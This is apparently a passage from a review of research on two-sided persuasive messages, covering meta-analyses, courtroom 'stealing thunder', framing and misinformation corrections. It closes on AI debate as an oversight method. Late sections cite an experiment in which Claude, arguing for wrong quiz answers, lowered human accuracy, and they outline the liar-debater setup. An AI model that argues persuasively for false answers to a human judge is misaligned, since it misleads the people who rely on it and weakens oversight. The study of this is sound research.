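Two-sided messages had an average advantage of .082 with opposed audiences and none with favourable ones. Allen nevertheless rejected prior attitude as a moderator. He had predicted from the elaboration likelihood model that favourable audiences would prefer one-sided messages, and they did not. Grouping the studies by audience also left their results too inconsistent to pass the 75% test. He mentioned education and familiarity with the issue, which had seemed important in the early experiments, only in an endnote.

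The 75% test is badly suited to this decision, because a moderator passes only if it accounts for nearly all the variation that sampling error does not explain. Allen had already found that message type mattered. Suppose an audience group contains refutational and nonrefutational studies in the same proportions as the whole collection, about three to one. The difference between their averages, .076 and −.060, then adds about .0035 to the variance inside the group. Sampling error in studies of average size contributes .0034, only about half of the total, so the group would be expected to fail the test even if prior attitude had a real effect. The failure shows only that prior attitude does not explain all the variation.

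The average for favourable audiences depends heavily on one study by Kaplowitz, whose 1,600 participants make up over half of the total for that group. Allen weighted studies by their number of participants, so this one counts for more than all the others together. Without it, the average falls from .002 to about −.065. On the binomial display, that is 47% persuaded by the two-sided message and 53% by the one-sided message, which is the pattern Allen had said was missing.

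This doesn't justify simply throwing out Kaplowitz's study. It is the largest in the group and so gives the most precise estimate of the effect in its own setting. It also leaves fewer than 1,600 people in the remaining studies, so sampling error alone puts a margin of at least .05 on either side of the −.065. The trouble lies in letting one study speak for favourable audiences in general. (Its own result must have been small, above .002 and no higher than about .07, or the two averages would not work out.)

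Later meta-analysts have mostly dealt with this through random-effects weighting, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. If so, a very large study gives a precise estimate for its own messages and audience, but is little more informative about other messages and audiences than a smaller study. O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for sidedness implies that true effects have a standard deviation of about .14. With that much variation, a study of 1,600 people would get about 1.2 times the weight of a study of 200, compared with eight times under Allen's weighting. Random-effects weights would probably have put the average for favourable audiences below zero.

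Allen's table also includes the 1949 Army data, with an r of .160 for men who initially disagreed with the broadcast and −.230 for men who agreed. Both groups heard the same programmes, so the topics, speakers and objections were the same. When favourable and opposed audiences come from different studies, these also vary and could produce a difference between the averages. The gap in the Army data is .39, far larger than the gap of .08 between Allen's two averages.

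But the two programme groups included only about 110 favourable men, so the margin of error on the −.230 is about .19 either way. The one-sided advantage also came entirely from the favourable men who had not finished high school. Prior attitude may therefore matter only in combination with something else, perhaps how many of the objections the audience already knew, which would not show up in Allen's table of favourable and opposed audiences.

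The studies in Allen's data also did not test refutational and nonrefutational messages equally often on favourable and opposed audiences, so the effects of message type and audience are partly mixed together. If only message type mattered and prior attitude had no effect, a favourable group in which 54% of people received nonrefutational messages would average .002, exactly what Allen found. An opposed group in which everyone received refutational messages would average .076, close to his .082. Without Kaplowitz's study, the favourable average is −.065, almost the same as the average for nonrefutational messages.

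The same overlap could also work in the other direction, making nonrefutational messages look worse because researchers tested them on friendlier audiences. The Army's two-sided programme, for example, was closer to nonrefutational than refutational, and it did poorly among men who already agreed. That result might be due to the men themselves, to the unanswered objections, or to presenting unanswered objections to people who had never thought of them.

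To separate these possibilities, we need the average for each message type with each kind of audience, ideally from experiments that include all four combinations. Allen sorted the studies by message type and by audience separately, so his analysis can't provide those averages. This criticism weakens his conclusion that prior attitude is irrelevant more than his conclusion that refuting objections works better than merely mentioning them, mostly because a new experiment had already tested the conclusion about refutation directly.

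### Three message types in one experiment

Jackson and Allen's ranking in 1987 depended on indirect comparisons. Some studies had compared refutational messages with one-sided ones, and others had compared nonrefutational messages with one-sided ones, so the two kinds of two-sided message differed in topic, audience and decade as well as in whether the speaker refuted objections. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared all three types in one design. It found the same order, with refutational two-sided messages the most persuasive, one-sided messages second and nonrefutational two-sided messages last.

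They also tested 17 messages, which helps separate the effect of mentioning objections in general from the effect of mentioning a particular objection. An experiment with only one message can't separate these effects, however many readers take part. If the bus lane speech loses support when the speaker concedes 40 parking spaces, the reason may be that unanswered objections do harm, or that people on Mill Road care a lot about parking. Messages on a range of topics are unlikely to have an unusually damaging objection every time. Allen and colleagues found consistent effects across the 17 messages, which is better evidence for the general ranking than the six nonrefutational studies in the 1991 meta-analysis alone.

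The discounting hypothesis predicts that people will find a two-sided speaker more credible and agree more for that reason, so comparing attitudes alone tests only part of it. In 1967, Weston found no such difference in credibility, even though rebutting familiar objections changed his students' attitudes. O'Keefe's later meta-analysis covered many more studies and examined credibility and persuasion separately.

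The discounting hypothesis could survive the poor results of nonrefutational messages if people give speakers credit for answering an objection but little or none for admitting it. *The credibility of refutation in two-sided anti-drug messages* offers some support for this. Its 853 adolescent participants read messages against binge drinking or marijuana that either refuted the opposing argument or left it unanswered, and refutation made the message and its source more credible. The result also depended on the type of argument and on how ambivalent the issue was. The experiment compared two kinds of two-sided message, so it doesn't show whether either was more credible than a one-sided message. Still, it suggests that an audience may take an unanswered objection as a sign that the speaker has no answer rather than as a sign of honesty.

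Results from recent experiments have been more consistent for the top of the 1990 ranking than for the bottom. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), corrections of health misinformation that acknowledged a counterargument and then refuted it produced slightly more agreement than one-sided corrections. The difference was statistically significant and appeared whichever source the correction was attributed to.

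The vaccine experiment by Okuno and colleagues also included all three types of message. Among participants imagining a severe new disease, willingness to be vaccinated was significantly lower in the one-sided group than in either two-sided group. The later message about side effects made the one-sided group more anxious, while anxiety fell in both two-sided groups.

Those participants later heard from the other side, and the two-sided messages had already warned them about what it would raise. Lumsdaine and Janis had found in 1953 that a two-sided programme had an advantage only after a second speaker replied. Most adults also already associate vaccines with side effects, so mentioning them probably gave few people a new reason to refuse. The nonrefutational message gave a figure for the risk, which may have reassured anyone who had imagined worse. An unanswered objection seems likely to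 do the most damage when it is new to the audience and nobody will raise it later.

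## Credibility and persuasion across 107 studies

In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, a random-effects meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Like Allen, he separated refutational from nonrefutational messages. He also separated consumer advertising from all other topics and looked at credibility as well as persuasiveness.

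O'Keefe's later summary for scholars of argument, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), reports an average r for persuasiveness of .08 across 42 studies of refutational two-sided messages and −.05 across 65 studies of nonrefutational ones. On the binomial display, an r of −.05 means that a speaker who mentions an objection without refuting it persuades 47.5% of people, compared with 52.5% for a one-sided speaker.

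These averages are very close to Allen's .076 and −.060. The two collections probably share many studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. But a few unusually damaging objections would affect an average of 65 nonrefutational studies much less than Allen's, which was based on six.

Both effects are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken translate an r of .10 into a difference of three points on an IQ-style scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15). On that scale, refuting an objection makes a difference of about 2.4 points.

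O'Keefe's explanation for the negative average is that a speaker who raises an opposing argument without refuting it gives the audience a reason to disagree. He wanted to know whether persuaders gain from arguing badly, for example by avoiding objections they have a duty to answer, and on this evidence they usually don't. That is encouraging for honest speakers, but the finding concerns how people argue, and someone defending a false claim can also raise objections and rebut them.

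Part of the .08 may come from the extra evidence in a refutation, such as the 60 empty spaces behind the library. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review includes 31 studies that varied the amount of evidence in a message. The version with more evidence had an average advantage of .225, almost three times that of refutation. To isolate the effect of refuting an objection, an experimenter would have to give the one-sided message another supporting fact of similar weight.

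### Advertising and other topics

O'Keefe's two distinctions produce four groups of studies. For each group, the table compares two-sided messages with one-sided ones. "No clear difference" means the average difference was not statistically significant.

| Two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational, not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational, not advertising | No clear difference | Lower |
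| Refutational, advertising (few studies) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Nonrefutational, advertising | Higher | No clear difference |

The credibility and persuasion columns match for refutational messages but not for nonrefutational ones, so two-sided messages can't affect persuasion only by changing the speaker's credibility. An advertiser who admits a flaw without answering it seems more honest but doesn't persuade more people. On other topics, which would include the bus lane, a speaker who does the same gains no credibility and persuades fewer people.

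A nonsignificant result in the table may still reflect a real effect, especially for refutational advertising, where there are few studies. The −.05 for nonrefutational messages combines advertising with all other topics. Unanswered admissions did no clear harm in advertising, so the average for the other topics alone is probably somewhat worse than −.05.

In a separate analysis, O'Keefe had found that attitudes, intentions and other measures of persuasion give equivalent average effects when researchers compare two forms of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken therefore treat these measures as interchangeable. Credibility does not follow this pattern, so its mismatch with persuasion is not just a quirk of measurement.

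### What an admission is worth

Attribution theory, which describes how people assign causes to events, may explain the gain in credibility. *The impact of refutation on credibility*, an account of the anti-drug experiment, applies the theory to advertising. Much like the discounting hypothesis, it holds that consumers conclude an advertiser is telling the truth when it admits a flaw, because the admission does nothing to sell the product.

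Martin Eisend notes in his 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising that a marketer who discloses something unfavourable because the law requires it, as with the health warning in a cigarette advertisement, seems less credible than one who volunteers it. Allen had already suggested that when a topic has well-known arguments on both sides, listeners expect a speaker to mention the other side, so they don't take the mention as a sign of honesty.

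Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a consumer thinks that 30% of advertisers are candid, and that half of the candid ones admit a flaw while only 5% of the others do. After reading an admission, the consumer should put the chance that this advertiser is candid at

(.30 × .50) / (.30 × .50 + .70 × .05) = .81.

Suppose a listener also thinks that 30% of speakers on a public controversy are candid, and that 90% of the candid ones and 80% of the others mention the opposing case. The same calculation then gives a probability of only .33 that a speaker who mentions it is candid, barely above the original 30%. Mentioning the other side is strong evidence of candour only when insincere speakers rarely do it.

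This would explain why unanswered admissions raised credibility in O'Keefe's advertising studies but not in the others. However, this is an after-the-fact interpretation, and other differences between advertising and public issues could also explain the result. For example, people may care less about toothpaste than about taxes.

The anti-drug experiment tried to test the part of Allen's explanation about well-known controversies, with mixed results. The researchers chose marijuana as a topic with two sides and binge drinking as one that nearly everyone considers bad. If Allen was right, an unanswered counterargument should have earned more credit from teenagers in a message about binge drinking than in one about marijuana. It did when the messages used emotional arguments, with the source's credibility rated 5.52 out of 7 for binge drinking and 5.19 for marijuana. With factual arguments,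 the ratings were 4.83 for binge drinking and 5.15 for marijuana. The topics also differed less than the researchers had intended. Participants in the main study saw both as mostly bad, rating marijuana use at 2.53 and binge drinking at 1.93 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive).

### Why credibility may not persuade

Advertising experiments mostly use ordinary products. Belch (1981) used toothpaste, and *Understanding two-sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007), which assesses theories about why two-sided messages work, used a pizzeria. If a pizzeria admits in an advertisement that it has only six tables, readers may find it easier to believe that the cooks make fresh dough every morning, but they also learn that they may not get a seat.

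Whether admitting flaws helps or hurts the advertisement should depend on how much it admits and how important the flaws are. A shortage of tables hardly matters to someone who wants a takeaway. Admitting that the pizza often arrives cold might be even better evidence of honesty, but it would give customers a strong reason not to order.

Each further admission adds less credibility. With the numbers above, one admission raises the chance that the advertiser is candid from 30% to 81%. A second, if independent of the first, adds about 17 points, and all further admissions together add at most 2. But each new flaw still gives readers another reason to go elsewhere, so a careful advertiser will admit one real but minor flaw.

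Insincere advertisers can also work out that admissions make them look candid, and once many of them make admissions, an admission is no longer good evidence of candour. Hornik (2010) lists two-sided appeals among the seven appeals advertisers use most, so some consumers may already have seen too many to be impressed.

The anti-drug experiment suggests that the link between a message's credibility and what people think about the topic can be weak. Refuting the counterargument raised credibility most in factual messages against binge drinking, from 4.31 to 5.16 out of 7 (an r of about .29). Participants who found a message more credible also tended to like it more, with a correlation of .52. But credibility had a correlation of only .16 with a negative attitude to the behaviour and .07 with intending to avoid it.

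If these correlations were entirely causal, teenagers would have disapproved of binge drinking more because they found the message credible. The effect of refutation through credibility would then be roughly the product of the two links, .29 × .16 ≈ .05 for attitudes and .29 × .07 ≈ .02 for intentions. Both are smaller than O'Keefe's average of .08, even though the calculation uses the largest gain in credibility in the experiment. The true figures are probably lower still, because teenagers who already disapproved of drinking may have found the messages more credible for that reason.

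Teenagers' plans to drink depend on much more than a leaflet they read in class, so the link might be stronger for an unfamiliar topic on which people have little other information. Still, Weston's 1967 thesis also found that credibility did not explain why rebutting familiar objections changed attitudes.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that changed trust but not opinions. Younis wrote six exchanges about where to donate money. In each, speaker A gave two arguments for one charity, and speaker B replied with an argument for another. Before giving this argument, B either restated A's case accurately, distorted it, or did not mention it. B's argument was the same in all three versions.

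In the first experiment, participants rated B's trustworthiness at an average of 4.72 out of 7 when B ignored A's case and 4.37 when B distorted it. In the second, distortion lowered ratings of how reasonable the reply was from 4.75 to 4.08. In the third, which measured attitudes and intentions toward the charities, distortion made no significant difference. Because B's reasons never changed, Younis suggests that people judged their quality separately from how fairly B treated an opponent.

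B's accurate restatement of A's case is a nonrefutational two-sided message. B seemed no more trustworthy after restating A's case than after ignoring it, which agrees with O'Keefe's result for topics outside advertising. Younis describes the lack of any effect on persuasion as consistent with O'Keefe too, but O'Keefe found nonrefutational messages on such topics significantly less persuasive. The most likely reason for the difference is that participants had just read A's arguments, so B's restatement gave them no new reason to disagree with B.

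Younis notes that lost credibility could still weaken a speaker's later arguments when they depend on the speaker's word. These short exchanges could not show that effect. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this idea, since people followed Claude's lead less often after they had apparently caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

The separation between credibility and persuasion also matters for an AI consultant. A judge may trust a consultant more for admitting a weakness and still choose the other answer because of that weakness. This is a good outcome if the consultant is defending the wrong answer, although it would count as a failure in a persuasion experiment.

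### Prior attitude and education reconsidered

O'Keefe also concluded that neither the audience's initial position nor its education substantially influenced the effect of sidedness. This contradicts the older rule, which recommended one-sided messages for people who already agreed and, in its first version, for people with little schooling.

The finding is good evidence against using either feature alone to choose a message, but weaker evidence that the audience makes no difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that meta-analysts mostly study "surface-level moderators", the ones they can easily code from published reports. Reports usually include whether participants were students, and perhaps whether they agreed with the speaker beforehand. They rarely include which objections each participant already knew, which is what seemed to matter in Hass and Linder's experiment.

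The rule's most striking support, from the Army experiment, also came from a combination of two features, little schooling and prior agreement. Testing such combinations takes many participants. By O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures, an experiment needs 195 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of .20. If the effect appears only when two conditions hold together, it needs that many in each of the four combinations, or 780 in total. Only 428 men in total heard either of the two Army programmes.

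A meta-analysis can pool more participants than a single study, and O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated an average effect for each pair of moderators with at least ten studies. Sidedness contributed 28 of these averages, and no average for any message choice was below −.071. The Army men who already agreed had an r of −.230, a much larger one-sided advantage. The combination that mattered in the Army data may have appeared in too few later studies to meet the ten-study minimum.

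More recent work on misinformation gives some support to half of the older rule, the advice to give opponents both sides. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* cites research in which two-sided corrections worked especially well for people who believed the misinformation more strongly. This was partly because they appreciated the source for acknowledging what they believed, and found it more credible. The research does not show that people who already agree respond better to hearing only one side.

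The corrections also differ from most messages in O'Keefe's collection in what they acknowledge. A correction of a health myth mentions the claim that believers hold, whereas a speaker arguing for the bus lane may concede a parking problem that an opponent never cared about. Prior attitude might then matter mainly when the speaker can infer from it which objection to answer.

### Two opposite effects in one average

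To compare 30 message choices, O'Keefe and Hoeken searched for meta-analyses through November 2019 and used the one with the most results for each choice. For sidedness, they used O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis. They rejected Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising because it listed several results from the same participants, such as two measures of attitude. Counting both measures would treat one group of people as two and make the average look more precise than it is.

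O'Keefe and Hoeken took O'Keefe's results as he had recorded them, so their average r of −.002 includes no experiment published after 1999. It is almost exactly what his two averages would produce together:

(42 × .08 + 65 × (−.05)) / 107 ≈ .001.

The small remaining difference comes from rounding and the weights given to individual studies. The average here is zero because refuting objections helped, leaving them unanswered hurt, and researchers had tested enough of each for the effects to cancel.

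Allen's overall average of .041 was higher mainly because about three quarters of his studies tested refutational messages, compared with two fifths of O'Keefe's.

It would be natural to expect that splitting the messages by type would also remove most of the variation between studies. It doesn't. True effects vary with a standard deviation of about .14, which is a variance of about .020. The gap of .13 between the two types contributes only

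(42/107) × (65/107) × .13² ≈ .004,

which is a fifth of the total. The other four fifths lie within the two types.

This allows a rough estimate of how each type would do in a new study. The figures below for the separate types assume that true effects follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount within each type. The last column gives the chance that the two-sided version would truly be more persuasive.

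| Two-sided messages | Average r | 95% prediction interval | Chance that two-sided is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 107 studies | −.002 | −.277 to .273 | 49% |
| Refutational | .08 | about −.18 to .33 | about 73% |
| Nonrefutational | −.05 | about −.30 to .20 | about 35% |

A two-sided message has about an even chance of being more persuasive than a one-sided message. If it also refutes the objections, the chance rises to nearly three in four, but the estimated interval still includes a case where the one-sided message persuades 59% of people and the refutational message 41%.

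The true odds for refutation may be slightly worse than this. O'Keefe and Hoeken warn that if researchers are less likely to report small effects, the published averages will be too large.

O'Keefe and Hoeken compare the situation to a medical treatment that improves health on average but harms some patients, where a doctor would want to know which ones. Until researchers know when the message form that is better on average will do worse, a speaker should choose that form but not count on it. Only two of the 30 message choices had prediction intervals that excluded zero. One was offering more evidence, with an interval from .040 to .395, so a speaker can add another good supporting fact with more confidence than a refutation.

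O'Keefe and Hoeken emphasise that researchers should also expect failed replications when effects vary this much. The studies in O'Keefe's collection averaged 188 participants. Under the assumptions behind the table, two refutational experiments of that size would find effects in opposite directions about four times in ten, even if neither contained a mistake, because of real differences between messages and ordinary sampling error.

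Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the quality of the refutation. O'Keefe's 2002 summary reports that strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when people examine a message closely. A weak answer to an objection might therefore make a message less persuasive to an attentive audience but go unnoticed by a distracted one. Hass and Linder saw something similar when an inadequate refutation made their early messages less persuasive. A meta-analyst who codes both weak and convincing answers as "refutational" will find widely varying results.

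Even the wide intervals apply only to new studies that resemble the old ones. In the typical experiment, people read or hear a short message once, cannot question the speaker and gain nothing by reaching the right conclusion. A judge in consultancy probably scrutinises refutations more closely than these participants, so the chance of about three in four is at best a starting guess for how often a consultant would gain by raising objections and answering them.

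## Competing speakers and entrenched attitudes

In a typical sidedness experiment, the audience hears only as much of the opposing case as the speaker chooses to mention, whereas in a debate an opponent makes that case. Some experiments have come closer to a debate by having a different advocate argue each side. In these experiments, an admission can help the speaker who makes it when the opponent doesn't respond to it.

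### Propaganda, debate and impartial presentation

The oldest direct comparison is Jarrett and Sherriffs (1953), *Propaganda, Debate, and Impartial Presentation as Determiners of Attitude Change*. On a Friday, 815 University of California students took a disguised test of their attitudes to the relative value of men and women in American culture. The following Monday, they each read one of five texts and took the test again.

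Two of the texts were one-sided, one arguing strongly for men and the other strongly for women. A third presented both cases as a debate, in an atmosphere of controversy. A fourth, by a single writer, set the two cases side by side without favouring either. The control group read an essay on an unrelated topic.

Jarrett and Sherriffs expected a one-sided text to move readers toward its conclusion, and it did. They expected the debate to move readers further toward the side they already favored, and the impartial text to make them more moderate. Both predictions held for the men. The women's results were hard to interpret because the women, unexpectedly, also started out pro-male. Some of the differences were not statistically significant.

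The form of presentation seems to have mattered for the men, since the debate and the impartial text covered the same two positions. Perhaps a contest encourages readers to take a side and judge its arguments leniently. Jarrett and Sherriffs thought the size of the shift would depend on how emotionally involved people were, but they could not check this because they had no satisfactory measure of involvement.

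This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes debate will correct an audience's biases, though a judge who has to settle a question of fact may read a debate differently. The topic here had no correct answer for readers to move toward, and their only task was to fill in a questionnaire. The impartial text is also not a two-sided message in the sense used so far, because its writer advocated nothing, and it is not much like a consultant either. The two one-sided texts are the closest match to consultancy, and each moved readers toward the side it argued for.

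### Disclosing damaging facts in court

Trial lawyers often reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), with students as mock jurors. In their criminal case, one group of jurors never learned the damaging fact about the defendant, a second learned it from the prosecutor, and a third heard it first from the defence lawyer and then again from the prosecutor. They made the same comparison in a second experiment with a civil trial.

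In both trials, the fact did less damage when the side it hurt brought it up first. The researchers' analysis suggested that this was because jurors found that side more credible.

A defence lawyer who leaves the fact for the prosecutor to reveal gives a one-sided message, while one who discloses it without explaining it away gives a nonrefutational two-sided message. In both cases, an opponent then attacks the message. Such admissions slightly reduce persuasion on average when there is only one speaker, but they helped in these trials because the jurors were going to hear the fact anyway. Lumsdaine and Janis had similarly found an advantage for their two-sided programme only among students who later heard a reply.

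Disclosure still has a price, since the best outcome for the defence is that the jury never hears the fact at all. Suppose 50% of jurors would convict if the fact stayed hidden, 70% if only the prosecutor revealed it and 60% if the defence revealed it first. (These numbers are invented.) If the prosecutor has a probability p of raising it, a silent defence can expect a conviction rate of

50% + p × 20%,

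compared with 60% for a defence that discloses. Disclosure pays only when p is above one half. In an experiment that ends after one speaker, p is zero, and an admission that costs anything at all looks like a mistake. In front of a competent opponent, p is close to 1. The average harm from unanswered objections and the benefit of disclosure in court could therefore both be real.

The courtroom experiments provide less evidence about refutation. The defence can put a previous conviction in context, for example, but can't rebut it. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams tested whether the lawyer had to play down the damaging fact when disclosing it. Disclosure worked even without this, so the lawyer didn't need to answer the objection. They also found evidence that jurors came to see the fact as less damaging, which could explain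 the effect regardless of what jurors thought of the lawyer.

Dolnik and colleagues then had the opposing lawyer tell the jurors that the other side had disclosed the fact to soften its impact, and the disclosure no longer helped. A speaker without an opponent does not face this risk. Inoculation research had focused on whether a defence survives an attack on the belief, but here the opponent attacked the defence itself, as a debater can.

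None of this shows that disclosure helps juries reach the right verdict. The mock trials had no correct verdict, and a lawyer can use the tactic as easily for a guilty client as for an innocent one.

### When political messages compete

Political scientists have studied competing messages in research on framing. A frame emphasises one consideration in a decision, such as the cost of a policy or the freedom it protects. In most early framing experiments, each participant received a single frame, and it shifted opinion, which suggested that politicians could easily steer the public. Dennis Chong and James Druckman pointed out, however, that voters usually hear from both sides.

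*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) studied opinions on two issues: a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Other people had rated the effectiveness of each frame beforehand, and the study used their ratings to classify frames as strong or weak. On urban growth, preserving open space was a strong frame for the proposal, and economic cost was a strong frame against it. Doubt about whether voters were competent to decide the matter was a weak frame against it.

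Participants then read different combinations of frames. A strong frame on its own moved opinion in its direction. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving people close to the opinions of those who had read neither. When a strong frame was paired with an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one's side, even if participants read the weak one more than once. A weak frame sometimes backfired and pushed people toward the stronger opposing side.

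This balance can disappear when people receive the competing messages at different times. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented the messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages presented together neutralised each other. When they were presented apart, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought about the first message more deliberately tended to keep the opinion they had formed from it.

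Competition therefore limits what one persuader can do, but it favors the stronger message. Chong and Druckman defined strength by how effective people found a frame, so they could not test whether the stronger argument was also true. If false claims can be made to sound as strong as true ones, competition will only make them cancel each other out.

Cancelling out would not be enough to make debate useful. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude raised accuracy from 70.2% by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. If two copies of Claude had argued against each other and their separate effects had simply added up, accuracy would have been

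70.2% + 12.2% − 15.1% ≈ 67%.

That is slightly worse than the result with no advisor, or with a single Claude arguing each side half the time. Debate can do better only if the exchange weakens the wrong case more than it weakens the right one. The framing experiments could hardly show this, because their participants mostly read separate messages in which neither advocate answered the other's points.

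### Moral convictions and other firm views

Chong and Druckman's participants mostly had opinions that a good argument could shift. People with firm convictions are harder to persuade, and the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty have examined whether such people are more willing to listen when a message acknowledges their side. They began with morally based attitudes in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021; in print 2022).

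The first two studies had 375 American participants in total. Young (2021) describes them in *When people hold morally-based attitudes…*, an article for the British Psychological Society. One study was about gun control and the other about free speech for Nazis. Participants stated their position and how much they based it on moral beliefs, then read a message that argued against their position. For example, people who thought that Nazis should not be allowed to speak in American high schools read strong arguments for allowing it. The two-sided version was nonrefutational because the writer also acknowledged that some people might find this "too much" for students of that age but did not answer the point.

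Participants reported their openness on a short scale of how willing they were to reconsider. Those whose attitudes were more strongly based on morality were less open after reading the one-sided message, but not after reading the two-sided message. The pattern appeared both on an issue that divides the public fairly evenly and on one where most people agree.

The advantage of two-sided messages grew as the moral basis of people's attitudes increased. These messages may have had no advantage, or even a disadvantage, among people with little moral stake in the issue, so the average effect across both groups could still be near zero or negative.

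In a further study, the two-sided message did no better than the one-sided one when the writer conceded only a weak version of the reader's case, such as the complaint that guns make upsetting loud noises. The acknowledgement seems to work only when it takes the reader's reasons seriously.

The last study recruited people who did not think everyone should always wear a mask outdoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two-sided message made them more open to wearing masks than the one-sided message did, and also increased their stated intention to wear them more often.

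In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, Xu and Petty (2024) extended the work to less moral topics in three studies with 963 participants. They measured attitude strength in several other ways, including how certain people were of their attitudes. Again, two-sided messages had a larger advantage in promoting openness among people with stronger attitudes, so the earlier result probably does not depend on morality in particular.

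These findings don't necessarily contradict O'Keefe's average of −.05 for nonrefutational messages, because that figure is for persuasion. In their 2026 article on homeopathy, *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker note that Xu and Petty found effects on openness but not on attitude change. Xu and Petty regard openness as a step toward changing one's mind, which is plausible but still needs to be shown. Liekefett and Becker add that some items on the openness scale measure little more than whether people liked the message.

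The mask study is harder to dismiss, because comparisons of message forms usually find similar results for intentions and attitudes. A difference in audience could explain its result, since Xu and Petty chose participants who already disagreed with the message and probably knew the reasons against masks.

### Newer tests on opinion and belief

Two experiments published in 2026 measured opinions or beliefs directly, and neither found that acknowledging the reader's side without directly answering it changed more minds.

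Hwangpo, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *Social Perspective-Taking as a Catalyst*, asked American adults whether schools nationwide should have to teach about climate change. Each of the 558 participants then read a mock Facebook post in which an experienced teacher argued for the opposite view. In the control group, the teacher gave only the case against the reader's position. In the second group, the teacher first gave three arguments that someone on the reader's side might hold and called them valid, then disagreed. In the third group, the teacher instead praised the reader's likely intentions, such as wanting what is best for children.

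Conceding the arguments raised the teacher's perceived fairness by 1.27 points on a five-point scale (r ≈ .56). Readers also felt that they had more in common with the teacher. Praising their intentions had effects roughly half as large. But neither opening had a detectable effect on opinion. Participants, including those in the control group, moved an average of 0.80 points toward the teacher's view on a ten-point scale. Conceding the arguments added 0.23 points (95% CI −0.12 to 0.58).

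That addition is equivalent to an r of about .06, with an interval from roughly −.02 to .16. The teacher spent a paragraph making the reader's case, called it valid and left it unanswered, apparently without becoming less persuasive. This fits the idea that mentioning objections does little to weaken a message for people who already hold them, although a small gain or a very small loss remains possible.

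The gain in fairness may be less impressive than it looks because, as the news site Silicon Canals points out, the longer posts did contain more of the reader's case. Supporters of the policy estimated that 27% of the information in such a post favoured their side, compared with 8% in the control post, so calling it fairer was partly accurate. Younis had found no gain in trust from a fair restatement, but in that study the speaker restated another person's argument about charities. People may give more credit when they hear their own reasons.

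The homeopathy experiments are a stronger challenge. Liekefett and Becker recruited Germans who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. In the third experiment, with 516 participants, one group read only about the scientific consensus that homeopathy works no better than a placebo. Four other groups also read about individual studies that had supported homeopathy. Participants read nothing else that countered these studies, so the studies were refuted indirectly at best.

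More people gave up their belief after the one-sided message than after any of the four two-sided versions, and the difference was significant for three of them. The fourth presented the favourable studies first, then asked readers how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy before showing them the consensus. People who have just called research trustworthy may find it awkward to dismiss it soon afterwards. Among readers who were asked about trust, those who saw the favourable studies first were 18 percentage points more likely to end in disbelief than those who saw the consensus first. The order made no significant difference when the question was left out.

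These participants were reluctant to give up their belief, so Xu and Petty's results might have suggested that the two-sided versions would be more persuasive. The concessions themselves probably explain much of the difference. Conceding that a speech may be too much for teenagers barely weakens the argument for free speech. But conceding that homeopathy worked in some studies gives participants direct evidence for the belief the message is meant to change, and some of them may never have heard of those studies.

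Liekefett and Becker nevertheless advise against relying on the consensus alone in a real discussion. No one replied to it in their experiment, but in a conversation a believer could respond with the favourable studies. The reader would then get the consensus first and the contrary evidence second. That order did especially badly when the researchers asked about trust after the first and before the second. Defence lawyers disclose a conviction for the same reason.

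Adding a rebuttal has given better results. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, 543 adults in China first read a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the influenza vaccine, so they knew the opposing view before they read the correction. Agreement with the corrected claim averaged 5.65 out of 7 after a refutational correction and 5.34 after a one-sided one, an effect size of about r = .13. The averages were 5.56 and 5.09 when the correction was labeled as coming from an AI chatbot, and 5.81 and 5.66 when it was labeled as coming from a health authority. The advantage of refutation did not differ significantly between the labels, so this is weak evidence that an AI speaker gains more from refutation than a trusted institution does.

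The researchers did not ask participants what they believed beforehand, so they could not tell whether the rebuttal worked on people with firm views. Xu and Petty's *Using two-sided messages to facilitate misinformation correction for strongly held beliefs* (2025) provides the evidence that two-sided corrections suit people with stronger beliefs. Those corrections acknowledged what the reader believed and then rebutted it. The teacher in the climate experiment gave an acknowledgement but no rebuttal before moving on to other arguments, which may be why readers found the post fairer but no more persuasive.

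## AI debate compared with a single AI advisor

Debate is useful only if it weakens false claims more than true ones. In their 2018 proposal, Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that it would, because they thought lying convincingly was harder than refuting a lie.

### The 2018 proposal

An opponent can expose a lie with a single fact that doesn't fit it, so a liar has to account for every fact the opponent might raise. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel to settle a dispute. The honest debater says that a small spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to defend a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and the liar needs another story. Irving and colleagues found it extremely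 difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

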